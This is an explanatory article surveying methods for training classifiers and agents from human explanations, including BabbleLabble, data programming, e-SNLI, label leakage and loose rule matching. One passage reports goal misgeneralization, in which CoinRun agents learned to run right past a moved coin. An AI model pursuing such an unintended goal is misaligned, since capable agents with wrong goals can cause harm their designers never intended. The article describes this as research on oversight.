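# Training Classifiers and Game-Playing Agents from Human Explanations in Natural Language

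## What it means to learn from an explanation

Learning from natural-language explanations is a branch of machine learning in which a system trains on people's reasons as well as their answers. Ordinarily, a person labels an example with the right answer, or a game awards points for a move, and the learning algorithm must work out what the successful cases have in common. Researchers in this branch also collect a sentence or two on why the answer is right, and look for ways to convert that text into a form an algorithm can use.

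In spouse detection, a program reads a sentence from a news article that mentions two people and decides whether the sentence suggests they are married. *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Joan Ridsdale, a payroll administrator from County Durham who faced a €16,000 tax bill "when her husband Gordon died". The label for this pair is "true", and the explanation is "because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2".

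The label carries one bit of information. From it, a learner can conclude that something in this sentence goes with marriage, but not whether that is the job, the county, the tax bill, the death or something else. With thousands of labelled sentences, the learner can rule out the accidental features, because tax bills also turn up next to unmarried pairs. The explanation identifies "her husband" from a single sentence, and the learner can then apply the same test to sentences that nobody has labelled. The test can also fail, because the annotator gave a decent reason for one label rather than a definition of marriage. For example, "Joan said her husband had met Gordon" passes the test, but Joan is not married to Gordon.

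### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is free text that gives the reason why an example has its label, or why an action was right or wrong. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) treats explanations as answers to the question "Why does data point x have label y?" *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a survey of 65 datasets, uses almost the same question. For a program that acts, *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) requires the text to connect the situation, what the agent did and the structure of the task. "Turning on the oven heats it up, to prepare for baking" qualifies, but "The oven is silver", though true, does not unless the colour matters to the task.

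This definition has borderline cases, including some of the best-known data. An explanation can give a learner little more than a label does. The e-SNLI collection holds about 569,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, crowd workers explained why the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, cites a pair in which the premise has men in green hats who appear to be at a gay pride festival, and the hypothesis is that men are attending a festival. The worker's explanation, "The men are attending the festival," repeats the hypothesis, so a learner gets roughly what it would get from the word "entailed".

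An instruction, such as a request to give all travel times by car, covers a whole class of cases in advance. Tan would class the spouse explanations as "procedures", which are close to instructions, because anyone could turn them into a rule for finding married couples without understanding why the rule works. Tan is right about their content, but most of the field counts them as explanations because each answers a why-question about one particular sentence.

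A highlight is a selection of words from the input. If the premise mentions a blond child and the hypothesis gives the child brown hair, an annotator can mark just "blond" and "brown". *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) reproduces the written explanation for this pair, that the child would not have brown hair if he or she was blond. This adds very little to the two marked words, and Hartmann and Sonntag note that the e-SNLI workers were encouraged to reuse the words they highlighted. Other explanations in the same collection add information that a highlight cannot. In one example, the premise has a race dog running on a track, the hypothesis has it running around its yard, and the worker wrote, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", a fact that appears in neither sentence. An explanation can also cite missing words, which nobody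 can highlight. One of Hancock and colleagues' annotators called a pair unmarried because "married", "spouse", "husband" and "wife" do not occur in the sentence.

A demonstration shows someone producing the right answer or behaviour. Hase and Bansal invent a case on the border between explanation and demonstration, in which the question is how many hours it takes to get from Addis Ababa to Dessie. Their explanation is that the trip is 400 km by road at 50 km an hour, so it takes about eight hours. This gives the reason for the answer, but it is also a worked solution that a learner could copy line by line.

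The last signal is the numerical reward, a score for behaviour. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) put 208 crowd workers in pairs, with one worker steering a robot around a collecting game while the other sent advice in their own words. Evaluative feedback such as "Good job" is close to a bare score, and the researchers' software converted "Not a good move" into minus 10. "You should have gone to the living room" is a command given after the fact. Explanations fall under what the paper calls descriptive feedback, such as "The light-blue squares are high valued". Evaluative remarks appeared in 63% of this study's episodes, descriptive ones in 34% and commands in 6%.

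Another difficulty is that people can know the right answer and give a bad reason for it. Tan cites an e-SNLI pair in which the hypothesis, that some bikers are on a stone road, follows directly from the premise. The worker chose the correct label but explained that spectators on the scene implied a bike competition, which is irrelevant to the label. Tan draws on older work in psychology to argue more generally that explaining takes more understanding than predicting, and that people's reports of how they reached a judgement can be highly inaccurate.

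### How classifiers and agents learn

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of labels. Inside it are adjustable numbers, its parameters, which the literature writes as θ. In the notation of Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, training on N labelled examples means finding

θ* = arg min (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

where x_i is an input, y_i its correct label, f_θ(x_i) the probabilities that the classifier gives to the possible labels, and ℓ a loss that grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks. In practice the algorithm makes predictions, measures the loss, nudges θ in the direction that lowers it and repeats. The formula has a place for the sentence about Joan Ridsdale and a place for "true". It has no place for "her husband".

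In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives a number, the reward, that reflects how well it is doing. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) calls this a weaker form of learning from labels, because the agent never sees the correct action. The agent's policy maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent observes the state of the environment, acts according to its policy, then observes the next state and the reward. Over many rounds, the algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward. When a reward comes at the end of a long level, it doesn't show which of several hundred actions earned it, so the agent has even less information than the classifier.

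Results for classifiers often come as an F1 score, and the spouse task shows why plain accuracy will not do. Hancock and colleagues tested on 2,697 pairs of names, of which 8%, or about 216, were married. A program that always answers "not married" is 92% accurate and useless. F1 combines two other quantities. Precision is the share of the program's "married" answers that are right. Recall is the share of the truly married pairs that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

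F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a classifier finds 108 of the 216 couples and raises 162 false alarms. Its recall is 50%, its precision is 108 out of 270, or 40%, and its F1 on a scale of 0 to 100 is about 44. Its accuracy is 90%, lower than that of the program that always answers no. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*, point out that the harmonic mean lies nearer the smaller of the two values, so strong precision cannot make up for very poor recall. They also point out that the score ignores correctly rejected cases, which suits a task where nearly every case should be rejected.

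### Input, target and prior

If the training formula has no place for a reason, someone has to make one. Hase and Bansal sort the attempts with Bayes' rule. Let X stand for the training inputs and Y for their labels. Then

p(θ|X,Y) ∝ p(Y|X,θ)p(θ).

The left side is the plausibility of a setting of the parameters once the data are in. On the right, p(Y|X,θ) measures how well that setting predicts the labels from the inputs, and p(θ), the prior, is how plausible the setting was beforehand. Training looks for the θ that makes the product largest. (Take the negative logarithm and the first factor becomes a loss like the one above, while the second becomes a penalty on implausible parameters.)

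An explanation used as an input becomes part of X, and the model receives it with the example before predicting a label. An explanation used as a target becomes part of Y, so the model must produce it along with the label. An explanation used as a prior changes p(θ), so that a classifier that ignores "her husband" starts with a lower probability than one that uses it.

A person or a program has to interpret an explanation before it can serve as a prior, because an English sentence is not itself a statement about a model's parameters. Hancock and colleagues' system, BabbleLabble, turns explanations into labelling rules. It counts as using explanations as priors in this scheme, because the rules bring the annotators' beliefs into training through noisy labels on new sentences.

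The scheme's categories are less distinct in practice. Hase and Bansal illustrate this with a toy problem in which a learner fits a line y = θx, starting with a bell-shaped prior over the slope θ. A teacher can lead the learner to the same chosen slope either by adding a copy of one data point with a suitable label or by leaving the data alone and shifting the prior. They do not claim to have proved anything similar for neural language models. One practical difference remains, because a model that takes explanations as input needs some explanation when it handles a new case, while a model trained on them as targets or priors does not.

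### Label leakage

That need creates a problem called label leakage, in which the explanation gives the answer away. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) includes an example from a multiple-choice question about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The options are "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion", and the explanation, written by a model, is that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. A reader who has that sentence can pick "exhaustion" without looking at the question.

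Human explanations usually leak the answer. Hase and colleagues trained a language model, T5, to guess the answer from the explanation alone, and counted each correct guess as a leak. By that measure, the crowd workers' explanations leaked about 97% of the time in e-SNLI and about 85% in CoS-E, a set of explanations for common-sense questions. This counts lucky guesses as leaks, so the true rates may be somewhat lower, though hardly by enough to matter. Leaks are to be expected, because people write explanations to support an answer they already have. For example, the spouse explanation above begins with the word "True".

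Leakage makes an experiment worthless when the classifier is given a person's explanation of each test case, though Hase and colleagues add that it does not make the explanation itself bad. If the classifier's score goes up in such an experiment, a person has in effect labelled the test cases, and Hase and Bansal warn that this human labour could be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

### Rules that fit the data equally well

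A spurious feature is a property that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. Ravuru and Srivastava give an example from MNLI, another large collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as e-SNLI. The odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. But "Ann has never been to Rome" entails "Ann never visited Rome". A classifier that relies on "never" does well on test data with the same correlation and badly on other data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls this pattern a shortcut.

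A correlation in the data does not prove that a model relies on it. Ravuru and Srivastava edited suspicious patterns out of sentences while keeping the meaning, then checked whether the prediction changed. Of ten patterns, the language models BERT and RoBERTa relied on nine and six, respectively. Neither relied on one of the patterns, even though its odds ratio was about 10.

Ravuru and Srivastava's formal definition of a spurious correlation is surprisingly broad, requiring only that the probability of a label changes when the feature is present. "Husband" meets that condition in the spouse task just as "never" does in MNLI. Ravuru and Srivastava exclude words that correlate with praise or blame in film reviews, arguing that those words are what the task measures. That seems correct, but the judgement depends on knowing what the task is for, which a table of correlations doesn't show.

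Explanations appeal to people who want to oversee AI systems mainly because training data often fits several rules, and an explanation can state which one the designers intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result from a replication.

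In another test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about lines or about yellow things, and the rewards were consistent with both. Langosco and colleagues think such failures may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

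More varied data is one remedy. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels helped a great deal. But someone first has to think of the rival rule and then build situations where it and the intended rule lead to different behaviour. An explanation such as "you scored because you touched the coin" might teach the intended rule without the extra levels. Lampinen and colleagues found some support for this when they trained agents to find an object that stood out in colour, shape and texture, so that any of the three properties predicted the reward. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning just one property followed that property more than 85% of the time when the three properties pointed to different objects. A program wrote those explanations, and they were never wrong or vague. Hase and Bansal also used artificial explanations, and found that these helped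 a classifier choose between correlated features only in a narrow set of situations.

### The question of transfer

Explanations would be of little use to an overseer who could list every case that matters, since labels or fixed rules would cover the list. The hope is that explanations transfer, meaning that they change behaviour on cases they did not cover. Tests of transfer include whether a classifier trained on an explanation about "her husband" does better on a sentence about newlyweds, and whether an agent told about coins in one kind of level goes after a coin somewhere new.

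A higher score after training with explanations does not prove that a model learned from their content. The explanations may have leaked labels or served as extra labelled data, or the gain may have nothing to do with their meaning. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) reports that language models became better classifiers after training with explanations, but also improved when random words replaced the explanations. To credit the content, a study has to compare real explanations with a control of that kind and then test on cases the explanations don't cover. Results obtained with flawless sentences generated by a program also may not hold for explanations written by crowd workers, which can include irrelevant details.

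## Explanations turned into labelling rules

With BabbleLabble, Hancock and colleagues turned each explanation into a labelling function, a small program that either labels an example or abstains. The explanation about Joan Ridsdale becomes a function that labels a pair of names "married" when "her husband" is within three words of the second name, and abstains otherwise. The researchers then ran functions like this one on 22,195 unlabelled pairs of names from news articles. Many of the resulting labels are wrong, but the functions produce a lot of them with little effort. Training on many noisy labels instead of a few careful ones is called weak supervision.

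Hancock and colleagues tested BabbleLabble on three tasks, each with a different source of explanations. For the spouse task, ten graduate students unfamiliar with the system wrote 200 explanations, from which the researchers drew 30 at random. The protein task is to decide whether a kinase, a type of enzyme, acts on a protein. Its explanations came from experts with little programming experience, on a project with OccamzRazor, a company that studies Parkinson's disease. The disease task is to decide whether a chemical causes a disease. Other researchers had already written labelling functions for this task in Python, and someone translated them into English so that BabbleLabble could translate them back. The disease task therefore tests the parser more than it tests the reasons people give while labelling.

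### From a sentence to a program

A semantic parser turns a sentence into a logical formula or code that a computer can run. BabbleLabble's parser uses 200 rule templates and needs no training. Some templates replace words with symbols, and others combine symbols into larger ones, until a single symbol covers the whole explanation. The parser can skip words it does not recognise, so it can still parse some explanations that contain typos. It returns every reading it can find, not just the most likely one. From 30 explanations for the spouse task, it produced 156 candidate functions, and only 10% of them were correct.

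Hancock and colleagues helped annotators write sentences that the parser could handle. They had already collected 500 spouse explanations from crowd workers and added support for the most common concepts to the parser. They gave annotators a list of these concepts with short examples, such as "X is within five words of Y". The parser still failed on some explanations. One referred to "the subject of the sentence", a grammatical concept that the parser did not support, and another used "the order of appearance" of two names instead of "X comes before Y".

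Filters then discard as many wrong functions as possible without using more labels. The semantic filter runs each function on the example the annotator explained, and keeps it only if it gives the annotator's label. Suppose the explanation is that "his wife" comes right before person 2. The word "right" could mean "immediately" or "to the right". A function based on the second reading looks for "his wife" on the wrong side of the name, so it doesn't give the annotator's label and the filter discards it.

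The pragmatic filters remove functions that give every example the same label, duplicate another function's labels, or correlate with another function. If several readings of one explanation remain, BabbleLabble keeps the one that labels the fewest examples. The semantic filter removed 19 of the 156 spouse functions, and the pragmatic filters removed 118. Of the 19 that remained, 84% were correct, compared with 89% for disease and 85% for protein.

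### Combining the votes

The remaining functions overlap and contradict each other, so BabbleLabble combines their votes with data programming, a method that Ratner and colleagues introduced in 2016. Let Λ_ij be the vote of function i on example j: 1 for yes, −1 for no and 0 for an abstention. Let Y be the list of true labels, which nobody knows. The model is

p_w(Λ, Y) = (1/Z_w) exp(Σ_j w · φ_j(Λ, Y)).

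For each example j, φ_j has two entries for every function. One entry is 1 if the function voted at all (Λ_ij ≠ 0), and the other is 1 if its vote was correct (Λ_ij = y_j). The vector w holds a weight for each entry, and Z_w makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this model, the weight on a function's correctness equals log(a/(1 − a)), where a is the function's accuracy when it votes. BabbleLabble chooses the weights that make the observed votes most probable, after summing over every possible set of true labels:

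ŵ = arg min −log Σ_Y p_w(Λ, Y).

The aggregator takes each function's accuracy into account, so it can overrule a majority. Suppose one function with 90% accuracy votes "married" and two functions with 60% accuracy vote "not married". The first vote is nine times as likely if the pair is married as if it is not, and each opposing vote is 1.5 times as likely if the pair is not married. With even prior odds and independent errors, the odds of marriage are 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4, so the aggregator gives "married" a probability of 0.8.

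The formula has no term for how common each label is, so it assumes even prior odds. But only about 8% of the spouse pairs are married. With that prior, the same three votes would give odds of about 0.35, or a probability of 26%, that a pair is married.

The aggregator has no true labels, so it estimates each function's accuracy from how often the functions agree. Two functions with independent errors agree when both are right or both are wrong. The 90% accurate function and either 60% accurate function will therefore agree on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the examples on which both vote, whereas the two 60% functions will agree on just 52%. The aggregator can calculate the three accuracies from these three agreement rates, provided that the functions are better than chance.

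The calculation fails when functions make the same errors. If the two 60% functions were copies of each other, they would always agree, and the same algebra would put their accuracy at 100% and the 90% function's at 58%. BabbleLabble therefore has good reason to remove correlated functions and keep only one per explanation. Drawing on different kinds of evidence also helps. *SALUS* (2026) describes a system that uses evidence from several AI agents to look for mistakes in a benchmark of database queries. Pairs of its labelling functions from different categories had an average correlation of 0.081.

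It is unclear how much the statistical model improves on majority voting. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared majority voting with an aggregator from Snorkel, the open-source project whose software BabbleLabble also uses. The final classifiers had F1 scores of 75.6 with majority voting and 75.2 with Snorkel on film reviews, 56.1 and 60.2 on comments about finance, and 61.8 and 60.7 on requests to a voice assistant. With FlyingSquid, an aggregator that assumes independent errors, the score on the voice-assistant requests was only 49.0.

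The last component of BabbleLabble is an ordinary classifier, a logistic regression, which trains on the aggregator's probabilities and is not given the explanations. Its inputs are words and grammatical relations around the two names or terms in question. On average, it scored 4.3 F1 points higher than the aggregator applied directly to the test examples, partly because it can pick up patterns that the annotators did not mention. In the disease task, two of its most heavily weighted features were the phrases "could produce a" and "support diagnosis of", though none of those words occurred in the explanations. The classifier can therefore label sentences on which every labelling function abstains.

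### Why wrong parses did little harm

With 30 explanations per task, BabbleLabble reached an average F1 of 46.6, compared with 28.9 for the same kind of classifier trained on 30 labels. Without the filters, the average fell to 31.2. Most of that drop came from the spouse task, where BabbleLabble without filters scored 15.7, almost the same as the 15.5 from training on 30 labels.

With the filters in place, better parsing made hardly any difference. Hancock and colleagues simulated a perfect parser by translating each explanation correctly by hand, and the average rose only to 46.8. The filters explain part of this. A badly wrong function usually either mislabels the example its explanation was written for or gives every example the same label, so the filters remove it. The wrong functions that remain tend to behave much like the correct ones. For example, one disease explanation cited a word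 starting with "improve" before the chemical. The parser also produced a function that looked for the letters "improv" anywhere in the preceding text, and it was as accurate as the correct function, at 84.6%.

The explanations were also imperfect, so the correct reading was not always the most accurate one. One annotator called a pair married because "husband" occurs right before person 1. The correct reading is 13.6% accurate. Replacing person 1 with person 2 raises the accuracy to 66.2%, presumably because in phrases like "her husband Gordon" the husband is usually the second person named. Starting from correct readings, Hancock and colleagues looked for functions that differed in a single element and found a more accurate one 57% of the time. They used the test labels for this search, so some of the improvements may be due to chance, and an annotator would have had no way to identify the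 more accurate functions.

These results suggest that BabbleLabble needed a relevant word such as "husband", a rough idea of where to look for it, and the label, but that the exact logic of the explanations was not very important.

### Are explanations 5 to 100 times faster?

Hancock and colleagues claim in their abstract that users can train comparable classifiers "5–100× faster" with explanations than with labels. This overstates the speedup because the ratios compare numbers of inputs. On average, 30 explanations took as long as 60 labels, so the actual speedup is half of each ratio.

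| Task | F1 with 30 explanations | F1 with 60 labels | Labels needed to match 30 explanations | Ratio of inputs | Ratio of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 50.1 | 15.9 | 3,000–10,000 | 100–333 | 50–167 |
| Disease | 42.3 | 32.6 | 1,000–3,000 | 33–100 | 17–50 |
| Protein | 47.3 | 42.1 | 150–300 | 5–10 | 2.5–5 |

The ranges are wide because Hancock and colleagues tested only a few different numbers of labels. The headline figure is based on the low end of each range, which in terms of time would be 2.5 to 50 times faster. Even this is generous for the disease task, where the explanations were translated from existing code, so nobody had to think of them. Of the other two tasks, the spouse task shows a large time saving and the protein task a small one.

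Classifiers trained on enough true labels also outperform those trained on explanations. On the protein task, 1,000 labels gave an F1 of 57.6, ten points more than 30 explanations, and on the spouse task 10,000 labels gave 55.0. Hancock and colleagues tuned all of their classifiers on development sets of 773 to 2,796 labelled examples. This kept the comparison fair, but someone with only 30 explanations would not have had the labelled examples to do it.

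A bigger worry is that the classifiers trained on labels were weak by later standards. A newer classifier usually starts from a pretrained language model and needs fewer labels. In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured how many true labels such a classifier needs to match one that also benefits from labelling functions. On four of six older benchmarks, it needed fewer than 200. Zhang and colleagues argue that those benchmarks are too easy, and the results on their own tasks support this. The classifier needed more than 1,000 labels to catch up when sorting bank customers' queries into 77 types, and also when sorting product reviews into 31 categories. When the task was to find unfair terms in online contracts, for which a law student had written the functions, it did not catch up even with all the available labels.

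Although researchers wrote the functions in those tests as code instead of deriving them from people's explanations of labels, the tests give some idea of where BabbleLabble's approach is likely to be worthwhile today. A task with two classes and a strong keyword, like the spouse task, may no longer be a good candidate.

### Explanations as features

*Joint Concept Learning and Semantic Parsing from Natural Language Explanations* (Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell, 2017), published a year before BabbleLabble, uses parsed text differently, as input to a classifier. Crowd workers wrote 235 statements about seven kinds of email, such as meeting requests and reminders. One statement was "Some reminders will have a date and time in the subject". These statements describe a whole category, so they are closer to instructions than BabbleLabble's explanations are, though the workers had sample emails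 in front of them. The parser turns each statement into a yes-or-no question about an email, and the answers become the classifier's features. The classifier still needs labelled emails to learn which answers matter, and it had ten in the main experiment.

The parser's training data did not show which readings of the statements were correct. Training alternates between two steps. The algorithm first estimates which emails each statement applies to, favouring readings that are plausible and that help distinguish the categories. It then adjusts both the classifier and the parser to fit those estimates. The trained parser produced exactly the right formula for about 30% of the statements, compared with 1% before training and 63% for a parser trained on correct formulas. The formulas could not express about a quarter of the statements, such as the complaint that some emails come from "weird addresses".

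Even so, the classifier's average F1 was 59.8, against 45.5 for a classifier that used only the words in the emails. With perfect parses it would have been 64.1. The 30% relative improvement reported in the abstract fits the comparison with the word-based classifier. A more informative baseline used only the statements about particular keywords, which made up nearly 30% of the total. It scored 52.2, so keywords alone could provide roughly half of the gain. For emails from a boss to an employee, the full set of statements did no better than the keyword statements (35.1 against 35.4).

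Hancock and colleagues also tried their own explanations as features and got an average F1 of 37.1, compared with 46.6 when they used them as labelling functions. The difference was large for spouses (33.9 against 50.1) and small for diseases (40.8 against 42.3). With perfect parses, features did slightly better on the disease task. The main advantage of labelling functions is that they can use unlabelled data. When Hancock and colleagues added more unlabelled sentences without adding explanations, BabbleLabble's score rose, but the feature-based classifier did not benefit.

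### Matching rules loosely

Rules applied strictly miss many of the sentences they should label. For example, an annotator might explain that a restaurant review is positive about the price because "The word price is directly preceded by fair". A strict version of this rule will not recognise "reasonable price" or "Decent sushi at a fair enough price". Wang, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Explanations with Neural Execution Tree*, found that crowd workers tend to write such detailed conditions, so the resulting rules are usually right when they apply but seldom apply. Their system, NExT, scores how closely a sentence satisfies a rule.

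NExT breaks each rule into parts and gives each part a score between 0 and 1. For keywords, a neural network measures similarity in meaning, so "reasonable" can partly match "fair". For distances, a sentence that just misses the limit gets a reduced score instead of zero. Conditions such as "to the left of" remain strict. Within a single condition, such as a keyword that must stand near a name, NExT multiplies the keyword and position scores at each word and keeps the highest product. Where a rule joins two conditions, with scores p and q, it uses the formulas

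p and q = max(p + q − 1, 0), p or q = min(p + q, 1), not p = 1 − p.

NExT compares each unlabelled sentence with every rule and gives it the label of the rule that matches best. If a sentence scores 0.9 on one condition and 0.8 on another, for example, a rule that requires both conditions gets a score of 0.7. Sentences with higher scores count for more in training.

Wang and colleagues used two kinds of task. In TACRED and SemEval, the task is to identify how two things in a sentence are related, such as a founder and a company. In the restaurant and laptop reviews, it is to identify whether the writer likes a particular feature. The comparison below includes classifiers trained on as many labels as annotators could produce in the time it took to write the explanations. Mean Teacher is a method for training a classifier on unlabelled sentences as well as labelled ones.

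| Dataset | Strict rules with data programming | Labels, equal time | Labels, equal time, with Mean Teacher | NExT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 30.8 | 30.4 | 25.9 | 45.6 |
| SemEval | 43.9 | 54.1 | 52.2 | 63.5 |
| Restaurant | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.1 | 75.8 |
| Laptop | 61.5 | 52.0 | 61.7 | 62.8 |

The laptop task is the only one where the strict rules, which follow BabbleLabble's approach, clearly beat labels that took the same amount of work. Rules and labels were about even on two other tasks, and labels were ten points better on SemEval. Wang and colleagues had an interest in showing that strict rules fall short, but their results are still a reason not to generalise from the spouse task.

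NExT did better than the label-trained classifier on every dataset. On the review tasks, much of its lead came from its access to unlabelled sentences. When the label-trained classifier could also use unlabelled sentences, through Mean Teacher, NExT's lead shrank to 1.7 points on restaurant reviews and 1.1 on laptop reviews, and the laptop difference is well within the variation between runs. On TACRED and SemEval, NExT stayed more than ten points ahead, so unlabelled data, at least as Mean Teacher uses it, cannot explain the gain there.

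Most of the benefit of loose matching came from the keywords. When Wang and colleagues made keyword matching strict again, the SemEval score fell from 63.5 to 54.6, whereas making distance matching strict lowered it by only 0.3 points. On TACRED, 170 explanations were as useful as about 2,500 labels. An explanation takes about twice as long to write as a label, so using explanations cut annotation time roughly sevenfold. However, Hase and Bansal later found no gain from NExT's explanation data when they gave the explanations as text to a different kind of model.

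### Classifiers that ask questions

In all of these studies, the system works with whatever the annotator writes. Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell (2019), in *Learning to Ask for Conversational Machine Learning*, instead trained a classifier that can query its teacher for the label of an example, an explanation of the category, or confirmation that it has parsed an explanation correctly ("Did you mean…?").

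The system builds on a method from *Zero-shot Learning of Classifiers from Natural Language Quantification* (Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell, 2018), which turns words like "usually" and "always" into probabilities. "Emails from my boss are usually important" becomes a constraint that the probability of an email being important, given that the boss sent it, should be close to the number assigned to "usually". The classifier can then learn from unlabelled emails by finding parameters that satisfy such constraints.

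A strategy trained by reinforcement learning chooses the next question. The reward for a question is the change in the classifier's F1 score after the teacher's answer, measured on 50 labelled examples. During training, the teacher was a program that looked up answers people had given earlier. After ten steps, the learned strategy did better than asking questions at random on 18 of 20 new tasks. When the researchers made the parser less reliable, the strategy shifted from asking for explanations to asking for labels. A teacher's first explanations improved the classifier much more than later ones. If this is true in general, 300 explanations would improve a classifier by less than ten times as much as 30.

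The learned strategy's advantage over random questions was smaller with real teachers. Twenty people each taught an email category over ten questions, and the classifier gained 52.4 F1 points with the learned strategy and 49.3 with random questions, compared with 60.7 and 55.1 with the simulated teacher. The strategy also uses the latest change in F1 to choose each question, so somebody has to label a test set for each new task before the conversation starts.

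### Rules written by language models

More recently, researchers have begun using language models to write the labelling functions. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) prompts code-writing models such as Codex. The prompt in *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) contains labelled sentences and an instruction to write rules with at most ten keywords or text patterns. Lam and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 only a description of the task and the names of the labels. None of these prompts includes a person's explanation.

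Rules of this kind often work no better than a simple classifier trained on a small number of labels. Lam and colleagues tested two earlier systems, Alchemist and DataSculpt, on eleven datasets against a simple neural network trained on a small labelled sample, usually about 1.5% of the data. The network beat Alchemist's rules on seven datasets and DataSculpt's on ten. Lam and colleagues' own system, EXPONA, matched or beat the network on all eleven. But two of EXPONA's three types of labelling function are small classifiers trained on the labelled sample, so its success is weak evidence about rules that a language model writes.

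Alchemist's rules fail on complaints that don't contain the phrases they list. One Yelp reviewer complained that a business was no longer open to the public, though a sign outside still gave its opening hours. The rule searched for phrases such as "rude staff" and "terrible", found none and abstained. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with crowd workers' rules, and a more capable author does not solve it as long as the rule has to be a list of phrases.

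Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DALL*, had people and a language model write the rules together. The user groups phrases by meaning and chooses how they map to labels, without writing code. The model suggests more phrases, proposes new rules and recommends labels for difficult examples, with reasons. In a study with 36 participants, nine to a group, those who used DALL labelled tweets to 85% accuracy in less time than those who labelled by hand or wrote functions in code. All the participants had computer science backgrounds, so the study does not show that DALL would work for the biologists or lawyers who might need it most. On a small set of 370 restaurant reviews, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, was about as accurate by itself as DALL and slightly faster. A current model would be much harder to beat.

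If a language model can label examples directly, it may not need to write rules. *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026) uses a language model to judge each candidate in context instead of combining labelling functions. A language model can also replace the parser in the feature-based approach. In *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces* (Wang, 2026), a model defined ten named features of customer-service conversations, such as whether the customer has proved their identity, and scored each conversation on them. A classifier trained on 60 conversations then reached an F1 of 86.2, against 65.9 for one based on word counts. The test had only 54 conversations, and the gain may come from what the language model already knew about customer service.

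A BabbleLabble function records why a particular person gave a particular label, whereas a function that GPT-4.1 writes from the words "positive" and "negative" records what the model associates with those words. Those associations may be good enough for labelling data with little human effort, but they are much less useful to an overseer who wants to convey an intention that the data doesn't determine. DALL preserves some of the user's intention, because users can reject or edit the model's suggestions. The more obvious use of a language model would be as a better parser for human explanations. It could presumably parse a phrase like "the order of appearance is X, Y", and researchers could repeat the 2018 experiments without showing annotators a list of permitted concepts.

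### What annotation experiments can test

An experiment that holds annotation time equal can show whether writing explanations is a good use of that time, but it is less suited to showing that the content of the explanations causes any improvement. BabbleLabble's filters, for instance, use the annotator's label to choose between readings, and its aggregator and unlabelled sentences might improve the classifier even when the rules are quite poor. One could isolate the effect of the content by generating random rules from the same grammar, putting them through the same filters and measuring the final classifier's performance. Hancock and colleagues did not try this. Their comparison between correct and incorrect parses is not a substitute, because most of the incorrect functions that survived the filters still contained the annotator's words.

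These experiments also don't show that explanations protect a classifier against spurious features. The semantic filter checks that a rule gives the right label for one example, not that the reason is good. One of the spouse explanations called a pair unmarried because the sentence mentioned more than two people and the word "actor" or "actress" came before one of the names. This is a sensible guess for news articles, which often list cast members, but it can mislabel actors who are married. Since the test sentences came from the same collection of articles as the training sentences, the rule could raise the score without teaching the classifier anything about marriage. Checking this would require testing the classifier on text such as celebrity wedding reports, where "actor" no longer suggests that two people are merely colleagues.

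## Collections of human-written explanations

BabbleLabble learned from 30 explanations per task. In the same year, *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) provided more than half a million. With collections of this size, researchers could train neural networks directly on the text of the explanations, without a parser.

### Collecting e-SNLI and CoS-E

Camburu and colleagues collected explanations for SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which each premise is an image caption and each hypothesis was written by a crowd worker. They showed new workers each pair with its correct label and asked why the label was right. Workers first marked the important words, then wrote an explanation that reused at least half of them. In one pair, the premise describes an adult in black holding a stick, and the hypothesis describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is "contradiction",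 and the explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

The training set has 549,339 pairs with one explanation each, and the roughly 20,000 validation and test pairs have three each. Some workers took shortcuts, such as pasting both sentences into "Just because … doesn't mean …". The researchers searched for these templates and had workers replace 11% of the explanations. They then graded 1,000 explanations by hand and estimated the error rate at 9.6%. The rate was 19.6% for entailment, where the hypothesis often nearly repeats the premise and leaves little to explain. *NILE* (2020) describes a stricter filter that drops any training explanation containing the whole premise or hypothesis, leaving about 532,000 explanations.

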